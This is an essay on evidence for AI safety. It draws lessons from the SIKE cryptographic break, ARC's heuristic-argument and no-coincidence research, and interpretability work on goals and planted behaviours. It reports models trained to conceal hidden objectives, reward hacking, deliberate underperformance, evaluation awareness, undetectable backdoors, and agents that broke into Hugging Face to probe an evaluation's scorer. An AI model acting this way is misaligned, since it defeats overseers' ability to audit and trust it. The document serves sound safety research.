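SIKE was an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. It was based on SIDH, a method for agreeing on keys that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. On 5 July 2022, NIST, the US standards agency, advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition to choose new encryption standards. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE later that month.

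*An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) lists earlier attacks, including a general one whose running time grows with the fourth root of a large prime number p. For the smallest version of SIKE submitted to NIST, p has 434 binary digits, so this attack would take roughly 2¹⁰⁸ steps. Castryck and Decru recovered the key for this version in about an hour on a single processor core. The largest version took about 20 hours, according to *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022). Their program also took less than five minutes to solve a $50,000 challenge set by Microsoft.

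To make the scheme work, SIKE's users had to publish where a hidden map between two curves sends certain points. Hiroshi Onuki (小貫 啓史, 2022), in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, notes that the attack uses this extra information and that the general problem of finding the map without it remained unbroken. So people who trusted SIKE because the general problem had resisted attack were relying on evidence about a harder problem than the one an attacker had to solve. There had been some warning, since by 2021 other researchers had solved two related problems that appeared in the proofs of other schemes.

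In *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, Jao (2022) publicly accepted the result and congratulated its discoverers. He mentioned a change to SIKE that might stop the attack, but warned that "attacks always get better, never worse".

### What carries over to AI alignment

These cryptographers were not writing about AI, so any lesson for alignment is an inference. One encouraging inference is that people can sensibly rely on arguments short of proof if the claims are precise enough for others to attack. A reduction specifies how long an attacker may run, how many queries they may make and how often they may succeed. When a scheme breaks, researchers can usually work out which part of the argument was wrong. The matching sampling principle has some of this precision, because it specifies an allowed error and a computing budget. ARC's public contest resembles Microsoft's challenge, though ARC's contest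 tests estimates for random networks, not the safety of a real model.

Developers could also apply Goldreich's sanity check to AI models. They could refuse to release a model whose estimated risk is too high, without treating a low estimate as evidence that the model is safe.

The idealisation is harder to carry over to neural networks. A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a relation, much as a proof in the random oracle model treats the hash values of different messages as unrelated. But designers of hash functions work hard to make this nearly true. Koblitz and Menezes trust random oracles more than another idealisation, the generic group model, because a well-designed hash function has no visible structure to exploit, whereas the mathematical groups used in cryptography all have some. Lindell's proof for Bluetooth ignored such structure. A trained network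 looks more like the groups, because gradient descent builds in whatever structure lowers the loss and nobody designs the result to be easy to analyse. ARC's random networks are closer to hash functions, so a good record on them would be weak support for using heuristic arguments on trained networks.

Bellare and Rogaway also required the scheme to be "independent" of the hash function, but did not formally define this condition. The silly protocol and the Fiat–Shamir attack both violate it, because each involves something built around a particular hash function. A network could similarly fail to be independent of the estimator used to assess its risk. If developers kept training a model until its estimated risk was low, they might get a safe model or one whose weights happen to make the estimate too low. This could happen even if the estimator was accurate on networks trained in the ordinary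 way.

Cryptographers also have a clearer idea than alignment researchers of what counts as failure. In a common definition of secure encryption, the attacker chooses two messages, receives one of them encrypted and has to guess which it is. The scheme is secure if no feasible attacker does noticeably better than a coin toss. Even so, *Another Look at Security Definitions* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2011) found "a surprising amount of uncertainty" about which definitions are right. Alignment researchers have not agreed on a definition of a safe model precise enough to criticise in this way.

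Mechanistic interpretability and heuristic arguments also lack a scheme like cryptography's for building up a record of failed attacks. A cipher can stay the same for decades while analysts try to break it, but AI companies replace their models within months, and nobody knows how much of the evidence about one model applies to the next. Even a long record can be poor evidence of security, as it was for SIDH, a key exchange protocol that survived for eleven years before it was broken.

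People can usually replace a broken cryptographic scheme. Users of OCB2 could switch to OCB3, and researchers broke SIKE while NIST was still evaluating it. Replacing a scheme doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded, but it gives cryptographers time to learn from their mistakes. Random oracles are therefore a reasonable risk in a system that people can repair. If alignment has a first critical try, developers won't be able to repair the system after a failure, so they would need more confidence in a heuristic argument than cryptographers need in a random oracle proof.

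## Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation that can be found?

Explanations can serve as a standard of evidence only if they exist and someone can find them. A network might do well because of countless unrelated accidents in its weights, and then there would be little to explain. ARC is betting that this doesn't happen. It also has a much less developed plan for finding the explanations.

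The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center took up this "no-coincidence principle" in 2025, in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for π to favour any digit. If 11% of the first million digits were 3s, that would be 10,000 more than expected, or 33 standard deviations, and anyone who noticed would look for a cause.

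An explanation doesn't have to be a proof. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

An unlikely coincidence doesn't always need a reason because, as in surprise accounting, it can arise just from picking one case out of many. Hilton therefore applies the principle only to coincidences far too unlikely for such selection to explain.

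The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses a thought experiment to show what a reason might look like inside a model. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Two sensors sit 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of steps, but scientists see this on 0.01%. The reason is the glider, a pattern of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps and so takes 100 steps to travel from one sensor to the other. A crude estimate of how often gliders appear by chance and pass both sensors gives 0.004%, which is 40 times the first estimate but less than half the observed rate.

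### A version for random circuits

The no-coincidence principle is too vague to prove or refute, so ARC looked for a precise version and settled on one about reversible circuits. These circuits turn a string of bits into a string of the same length and never give two different inputs the same output. A circuit on 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

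This property is extremely unlikely to arise by luck. For n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each would have about one chance in a million of giving an output that ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million such cases. With N = 2²ⁿ inputs to consider, the chance of finding none is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^N ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, this probability is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. There are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits of this size with the layout Neyman suggests, so none should have the property by luck alone. But some do, such as a circuit that flips every bit, which turns the 20 final zeros into 20 ones.

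ARC conjectures that every circuit with property P has some structure that explains why it has P, and that a short message can describe this structure. More precisely, ARC conjectures that there is a fast program V, the verifier, that reads a circuit and a string of advice and accepts or rejects the circuit.

1. If a circuit has property P, some short advice makes V accept it.

2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

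"Fast" and "short" mean that V's running time and the length of the advice grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. ARC suspects that the advice doesn't need to be much longer than the circuit's description.

ARC first considered the property of outputting 1 on every input, but a verifier could recognise most circuits with that property by running them a few times, without any explanation. Sampling is little help with property P, because finding a single input that violates it in a typical circuit with n = 100 would take about 10³⁰ random tries.

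The 99% also matters, because if V had to reject every circuit that lacked the property, the advice would be a short certificate that none of the 2²ⁿ relevant inputs violates the property. Short certificates would then exist for every problem of this type, which would mean that NP = coNP. Most computer scientists think this is false, and ARC agrees.

Because of this allowance, V can accept a circuit that doesn't have the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ cases now matter, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of breaking the property, so the circuit has the property with a probability of about 37%. Since V can't tell which of these circuits have the property, it has to accept them all when the advice points out the untouched bits, and it would be wrong about 63% of them. An accepted explanation therefore shows only that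 the property would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. A developer needs to know much more than that about a dangerous behaviour.

### What would refute the conjecture

Refuting the conjecture would require showing that every fast verifier either accepts more than 1% of random circuits or misses some circuit that has the property. One commenter argued that nobody could present a proven counterexample, because the proof that the circuits had the property could itself serve as the advice. Neyman replied that a proof might show that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying the circuit. If the conjecture is true, ARC expects that it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they probably can't rule out that a circuit has the property by chance.

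There is little evidence so far. Neyman reports that when ARC generated small reversible circuits with the property, the structure responsible for it was obvious at a glance. He acknowledges that this may change as circuits get larger.

Hilton described a simpler setting in which a version of the principle is true. It is a random graph with three groups of 10,000 points, where each pair of points from different groups is joined with a probability of 1%. The graph should contain about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. If it contains far more than 10 million, short advice can convince a verifier that something is unusual, even if the verifier doesn't have time to count them. ARC decided that this setting was too simple to be informative and moved on to circuits.

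Reported expert opinion is mostly unfavourable. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, an ARC researcher says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. In the notes *Refuting NCP*, a sceptic expects the principle to hold for many "squishy systems", roughly those that can be compressed, but not in general. Another critic argued that most mathematical truths are arbitrary and have no explanation shorter than checking them. Hilton's point about selection partly answers this objection, since ordinary arbitrary facts are not outrageous coincidences, but it doesn't show that outrageous coincidences always have explanations.

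ARC says that refuting the conjecture might make it lose faith in explaining networks and change direction, unless the conjecture failed for a technical reason unrelated to explanations. A proof would be of limited help, because trained networks are not random reversible circuits and the conjecture is only that good advice exists, not that anyone can find it.

### Can one language hold both logic and statistics?

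A former ARC intern had a more basic objection to heuristic arguments. ARC wanted a single formal language for logical proofs and statistical estimates, modelled on arguments like the one about twin primes. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* recounts that the intern left after about three months, convinced that the two don't combine. Simple patterns such as independence appear in both mathematics and statistics, but they also appear in many other places. The colours of cats, for example, are random in a predictable way, but that doesn't mean there must be a joint theory of statistics and cats.

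He partly withdrew the charge after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed him why the no-coincidence principle mattered. Suppose a circuit always outputs zero. The reason might be logical. For example, the circuit might search for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis when none exist. Or the reason might be statistical. Part of the circuit might behave like a random hash function with a 100-bit output, and the circuit might output one only if all 100 bits are zero, which has a chance of one in 2¹⁰⁰ for each input. A full list of the reasons why circuits behave surprisingly would need both kinds, often within the same circuit.

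This makes a common language a sensible goal, but he thought ARC could expect too much from it. Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof in a given system, so we will not be able to find some logical reasons. Encryption can also hide a reason from anyone who lacks the key. He doubted that heuristic arguments would help much with deception that is hard to detect for cryptographic reasons, and wanted more work on particular systems.

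### Explanations that exist but stay hidden

The cryptographic problem is most serious for people who see only the finished network. An indistinguishability obfuscator is a program that scrambles other programs without changing what they compute. If two equally long programs compute the same function, nobody with a feasible amount of computing power can tell which one a scrambled version came from. Most cryptographers believe such obfuscators are possible, according to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, whose author says he doesn't speak for the whole organisation.

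If an obfuscator scrambles the circuit that flips every bit, the result still has property P, and it still has a short explanation, consisting of the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices. A verifier could rerun the obfuscator with the same choices and check that it produces the same scrambled circuit. But someone who has only the scrambled circuit may have no feasible way to recover the original. The no-coincidence conjecture can therefore be true even if nobody can find the explanations.

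An obfuscated network could also conceal a dangerous mechanism behind good behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers pairs of quite different mechanisms that nobody could feasibly tell apart, and stresses how much trouble they would cause many existing approaches to alignment. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone who controls the training of certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection will reveal. In its work on defending against backdoors, ARC found that obfuscation rules out an efficient defence for programs in general, though not for simpler classes such as decision trees.

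ARC proposes building the explanation while the network is training. Whenever gradient descent adds structure to the weights, a program would record it as advice for the estimator. Mike gives the example of a model that learns a chemical fact people don't know, for instance that certain compounds improve refrigerators but damage the ozone layer. If the advice includes this fact, the estimator can use it when estimating catastrophic risk. He thinks extracting all such facts from the finished network would be infeasible, but extracting them as the network learns them is probably feasible.

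A complete record of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, could in principle be very short, because the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight. But anyone using this record would have to repeat the training. Mike suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer but quicker to run than the last.

This is a reasonable response to obfuscation, because the person watching the training sees the steps that the scrambled code hides. But an auditor or regulator who received only the finished weights could not produce the explanation. They would need a trustworthy record of the whole training run, whereas most of the interpretability methods in earlier sections need only the finished network. If an attacker supplied already scrambled weights as the starting point for training, a record of the later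 steps would not reveal what those weights contained.

### Brute facts and hidden deception

Observing the training doesn't determine what the explanation has to cover. David Matolcsi worked on theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, and afterwards wrote a series of posts on why he had become sceptical. His colleagues usually gave their most ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, but he thought the chance was much lower. He found the no-coincidence principle dubious, though somewhat plausible in mathematics. He was most worried that language models also rely on facts that have no mathematical reason.

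If a model reads "Barack", it predicts "Obama". The full reason involves the 2008 election and the events that led to it, all of which happened outside the network. For anyone explaining the model, it is a brute fact about the training data that "Obama" follows "Barack". ARC calls this an "empirical regularity". But once researchers allow brute facts, they could also say it is a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to. They would then leave unexplained what they most need to understand, and a deceptive model would pass. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts can go unexplained.

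At the time, ARC hoped it would not need to draw a line. Instead, a loss function would score how much each part of the behaviour mattered, and the search for explanations would use its limited computing power on the parts that mattered most. Matolcsi objected that nobody knew how to write such a loss function. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards, so the search might use up its computing power working out Newton's physics before it reached the parts of the model that could be involved in deception.

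ARC usually answered that an explanation needs to contain only as much knowledge as the model does. Matolcsi doubted that this makes sense for a neural network. It is certainly meaningless to ask what ARC's tiny network for finding the second-largest number "understands".

He had a similar worry about explanations that appeal to someone's goals. We expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job, and we rarely know more than that. If an AI guards a diamond, we could explain why the cameras show it in place by saying that the AI is competent and wants them to show it. But that explanation is true whether the AI has protected the diamond or tampered with the cameras.

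One commenter replied that gradient descent already divides a model's capacity sensibly, memorising some facts and deriving others, so an explanation trained in parallel might divide its capacity the same way. The comparison is limited because the explanation has to account for scheming even when scheming doesn't affect the model's performance, whereas gradient descent only has to lower the loss.

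### Facts about data and facts about computation

In 2026, a commenter who had recently returned to ARC, almost certainly Christiano, replied to Matolcsi. He said that in 2025 ARC had expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as the fact that a chess queen is worth nine pawns. He agreed that this was alarming, because "the model tells the truth" could then also be a brute fact.

ARC has since dropped the idea and now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. Under the matching sampling principle, for example, researchers should be able to deduce how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chances against a given opponent, more accurately than they could by playing out games. Only data from an unknown source, such as text written by people, may contribute brute facts.

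ARC would choose among brute facts by their simplicity. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would prefer an explanation that derived the behaviour from simpler facts over one that assumed it. ARC would treat facts about tools the same way, so if a model uses a calculator, the explanation can include the learned fact that the calculator gives correct answers.

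The reply also removes most of the competition for the search's budget. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC now wants one explanation, about the same size as the network, that helps answer typical questions about it. The explanation can leave out unimportant details because the estimator can work them out by running for longer. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may require about n more bits of advice. ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to model, and it proposes to learn whatever is needed to predict the model's loss.

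These answers make ARC's plan easier to test, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a chess program by calling the behaviour a brute fact. They also make the plan more ambitious, as acknowledged in the reply, and postpone the question of real data. An ARC researcher had already conceded to Matolcsi in 2025 that no realistic application to alignment can avoid that question, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

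Mike defends treating the data and the model differently. Gradient descent has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, so researchers have to examine its internals. Unless someone has deliberately poisoned the training data, nothing has shaped the world that way, so researchers can learn about the data from samples.

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever some measurement of its input exceeds 4. The measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0, so the model misbehaves on about one input in 32,000. A tester who runs it on 10,000 inputs will most likely see no failures. Someone who understands the model can use the same 10,000 inputs to estimate the mean to within about 0.01, and then calculate the failure rate to within about 4%.

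That is an enormous improvement, but it depends on the bell curve being accurate. If extreme inputs are more common than the curve implies, the calculated rate could be far too low, and testing 10,000 ordinary inputs might not reveal it. Rare failures often depend on unusual inputs, which are the ones we learn least about from samples. Even a perfect explanation of the model would leave this uncertainty about the inputs.

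### No worked case yet

ARC has spent very little time on real data, and it has not yet shown that the earlier steps work. Mike calls this part of the agenda half-baked. ARC's best guess is that advice should be a form of compression, since a network with any strange property has a shorter description than a random one. But the shortest description of a network may take far too long to decompress, and it mixes meaningful structure with random detail. ARC is therefore looking at measures that limit decompression time and count only the meaningful structure.

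Mike says the lack of clarity is because ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He says good toy examples would be a huge win, and continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag". ARC did explain its ten-parameter network for picking the smaller of two numbers, but researchers worked out the explanation by hand. The plan needs a program that can explain every structure a large network acquires, while the network is still training.

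## Can a model's goals be read from its mechanisms?

Developers would most like an explanation of a model to identify its goals. Test results can't establish what those goals are, because a model may behave well in tests for reasons that lead it to behave badly elsewhere. Some interpretability researchers hope to find the goals inside the network instead. So far they have found plans in small game-playing networks and identified some of the behaviours that other researchers had planted in language models.

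### One record of behaviour, several goals

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its abilities but was using them for something other than reaching the coin, a failure they call goal misgeneralization.

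"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training, so nothing in the agent's training record could tell them apart. Langosco and colleagues express the inference from behaviour to goals with Bayes' rule. For a goal R and an observed run τ,

P(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) P(R)

where P(R) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and p(τ | R) is how likely an agent with that goal would be to produce that run. Suppose an observer is 90% confident that the agent is after the coin and gives "go right" the other 10%. As long as the coin is at the right-hand end, both goals predict the same runs, so the observer will still be 90% confident after watching 100,000 levels. Now someone moves the coin to the middle, and the agent misses it. If a coin-seeking agent would do so 5% of the time and an agent going right 50% of the time, the observer's confidence falls to 47% after one such level and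 8% after two.

A well-chosen test is therefore very informative, but testers have to think of the rival goals first. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to show that their agent was heading right and not towards the tall wall at the end of each level. Scores can also mislead. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent managed 55.50%, and the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than any interest in coins.

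More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues' agent pursued the coin far more reliably when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it elsewhere. But in these experiments the researchers knew which correlation to remove. Nobody could list everything that happened to coincide with good behaviour in a language model's training.

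Behavioural evidence has some theoretical limits. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derive bounds on how well anyone can predict its actions in new environments from its behaviour alone. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent pursues that goal optimally and generalises perfectly, and the observer can design its environments. These conditions are unlikely to hold for language models. A language model may fail a test because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, or pass because passing serves some other goal.

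### What a goal would be inside a network

To show that an agent wants coins, researchers would have to find something in its network that ranks possible outcomes and show that this ranking affects what the agent does. A representation of where the coins are would not be enough, since an agent that avoided coins would need one too. Researchers would also need a reason to think that the ranking still applies in untested situations. In a conventional chess program, anyone can look up the ranking in the source code, but a trained network may not have a separate part that ranks outcomes.

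One maze-solving network seems to have several goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), researchers looked at 128 channels (grids of activations covering the image) about halfway through the network. Eleven of them tracked a piece of cheese. Replacing their activations with those from another maze changed the agent's behaviour if the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, so these channels do influence its decisions. But in some mazes the agent headed for the top-right corner instead of the cheese, and the paper describes the network as having "multiple, context-dependent goals". In the CoinRun agent, Langosco and colleagues found that the part that chooses moves and the part that predicts future reward had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

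Even a single representation can leave the goal unclear. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. The line had been yellow in training, so one representation could have stood for either a yellow object or a line. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes distinguishing the syntactic properties of goal representations from the semantic ones, or roughly, how a system encodes a goal from what the encoding refers to. An intervention can show that an encoding drives the agent, but researchers still have to infer what the encoding refers to from the cases they try.

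Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective fact about a system's goals. They discuss a definition on which a mouse has the goal of getting cheese to the extent that this hypothesis predicts its movements. But it is unclear whether the goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. And if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, random wandering becomes indistinguishable from skilled pursuit of the black hole. Examining a network's internals avoids some of these problems but creates others. Researchers can train a probe to separate networks they consider goal-directed from networks they don't, but the probe may not generalise beyond their examples.

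This is a good argument against expecting to find one exact sentence that states a model's goal. Developers can often manage with a coarser description. They may not care whether the goal is to survive or only to complete a task, if either would lead the model to disable its monitoring software.

### Plans in a box-pushing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid until each is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards, without an explicit model of how the game works. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

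The researchers trained linear probes to read from the network's activations whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Together, the predicted pushes formed routes from boxes to targets, which became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move. To test whether these routes affected the agent's behavior, the researchers used levels where a box could take a short route or a long one, and added the probe's directions to the activations so that the network would represent the long one. In the last layer, this made the agent solve the level by the long route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random directions of similar size.

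A probe can also read information that the network hardly uses, so accurate predictions don't show that the probe has found what controls the agent. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a probe that predicted the player's movements fairly well, with an F1 score of 72.3 out of 100 (a measure that counts both misses and false alarms). But when they changed the activations to alter this prediction, the agent's action changed accordingly only 7.1% of the time.

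A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explained much of the gap. The researchers examined the network's 96 channels one by one and found that 59 held planned moves. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The earlier probes had also given weight to channels that correlated with the plan without causing it. The researchers could see in the weights how the network builds a path. It extends the path forwards from a box and backwards from a target, and abandons it at obstacles. Multiplying those weights by 1.4 enabled a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

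They also claim, more boldly, that these channels contain a learned value function that differs from the training reward. Each step costs the agent 0.1 points, so a 10-step route should be worth 0.4 points less than a 6-step route to the same target. The channels don't record this difference. The network usually takes the shorter route because it extends every path by a few squares at a time and completes the shorter one first. The researchers used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

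This is a small version of what alignment researchers hope for, because reading the mechanism revealed a preference that the reward had not specified and showed how to make it affect the agent's behavior. But the researchers already knew what the agent was supposed to do, and the agent does it. They also could not label 21 of the 96 channels. It is debatable, too, whether the network has a value function. The 2024 team looked for a representation of each plan's value, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't choose between plans by comparing their values.

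Arghal and colleagues carried out a similar study on a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through a grid described in text. Probes recovered its planned moves and a rough map, including the approximate positions of the agent and its destination. After the model had reasoned in writing, its activations contained less information about the map and more about the next move. When the grid contained a key but no door, the agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. The model might have a weak goal of collecting keys, or it might assume that a key in a game must be useful, and knowing its map and planned moves isn't enough to tell which.

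### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers usually don't know what a language model's goals are, so they can't check whether a method has identified them correctly. They get around this by planting a behaviour and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue and conceal a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Three of four teams discovered the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, but they also tried to trick the model into revealing the objective and searched its training data, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

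A game like this is hard to repeat because the players now know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and made 56 models to test it on. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, inventing citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

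| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, with activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, with replies whose opening words a second AI had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, with raw text begun by a second AI for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools all used a second AI to write many varied inputs, and none of them looked inside the model. Tools that looked inside helped on the easiest models, those trained on documents and only lightly trained against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with tougher training against confessing, they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty made results worse because the models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

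The benchmark includes a newer tool, the activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain words. It did well in one of the cases the researchers describe, a model that was selectively sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with the oracle. It succeeded 15 times by having the model continue replies or texts begun by another AI, which, like chat, requires no access to the model's internals.

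What can be learned from a model's internals also depends on which inputs the model receives. One model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools for reading internals helped to find this, probably because most of them recorded activations on 50 general-purpose prompts, which may never have triggered the favouritism. The investigator usually succeeded when it made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. But looking only at outputs can also fail. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game from 2025 in which outputs alone were not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

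These numbers also give a rough estimate of how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden goal. Suppose that chance is 10% before the audit, and that an audit would find a hidden goal 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%. With the 22% average success rate on the hardest models in the benchmark, it would fall only to 8%. Real audits would be even less informative, because the investigator makes ten guesses, and nine may be wrong even in a successful run. With a real model, nobody could look up which guess was right.

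### Traits that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas a goal that arose throughout training might be spread much more widely. Many of the planted behaviours are also more like habits than goals. A model that becomes peppier as a conversation goes on needn't be trying to achieve anything.

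Emergent misalignment is closer to the real problem. A model fine-tuned on one narrow task starts to misbehave in many unrelated ways that nobody specified. In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to link this to features for personas, roughly the kinds of character that a model can adopt. Developers could use such a feature as a warning that bad behaviour in one area is likely to appear in others. They would learn less from it about what the model would do with an opportunity it never had in training, because people with similar characters can want different things.

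Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, also arose without anyone planting it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment. The model appeared to show none, but it was also much better than earlier models at detecting tests. Anthropic's researchers took the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was in a test and compared them with its activations on a prompt stating that it was talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference while the model ran. This seemed to suppress its evaluation awareness, so they could go back to measuring its behaviour.

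The researchers changed the model's belief about its situation and learned about its goals only from how it behaved afterwards. This could still be one of the more useful things that access to a model's internals provides, because a central worry among theory-first researchers is a model that behaves well only in tests. But the method was crude, and Nanda says that attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to it. A model that stops mentioning tests may also still represent them in another direction that the subtraction missed.

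Nanda calls sparse autoencoders "pretty great" for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, although they did worse than a linear probe in his team's experiments. In *AuditBench*, however, autoencoders gave the investigator little benefit overall, partly because the investigator failed to follow up the clues. When it examined a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests, the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions.

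### The motive behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not stealing the answer keys. It inferred this from the agents' actions and written reasoning.

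The inference resembles the CoinRun problem. Agents with either motive might break into the same systems and differ mainly in what they looked for there. Written reasoning can help tell the motives apart, but only if it reflects the computation that chose the actions. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, so it may help investigators less in future cases.

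Internal evidence could separately check METR's explanation. If investigators could find where the model represents its uncertainty about the scorer, they could rerun it from just before the break-in, replacing the activations there with ones from a run in which it already had information about how the scoring worked. METR's explanation would gain support if the model then no longer tried to break in. If it still tried, investigators would have to consider other motives. They would need the model's weights and a close reproduction of the situation, including the messages the agents had exchanged. They would also have to make sure that the intervention didn't create a motive of its own, just as steering towards honesty created false confessions.

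Nanda had suggested work of this kind in 2025. A model caught putting a security hole into important monitoring code might be scheming or merely confused, and he doubted that anyone would respond properly without a rigorous account of what had happened and why. He considers producing such an account tractable for interpretability researchers. It is easier than certifying a model in advance, because the investigators know which action to explain.

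### Good outputs for the wrong reasons

ARC has considered mechanistic anomaly detection, which avoids identifying goals. It tries to detect when the reason for a good-looking output has changed, without knowing in advance what the bad reason would be. In the earlier example of an AI guarding a diamond, the cameras show the diamond in place whether the AI has protected it or tampered with the cameras.

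Mark Xu, a co-author of ARC's 2022 paper on heuristic arguments, explained the idea to Filan on AXRP in 2023. He discussed how to detect an AI that checks the date before every action, behaves well before day 50 and kills everyone from then on. If training covers only the first 40 days, the AI behaves well throughout training.

1. Researchers obtain a heuristic argument for why the AI behaves well in training. It has to mention the date check, because the AI would otherwise have behaved badly.

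2. The argument therefore includes the claim that the check always finds a date before day 50.

3. On day 50 this claim becomes false, so the argument no longer explains what the AI does.

4. A monitor flags the action and takes the AI offline, even if nobody knows what the AI was about to do.

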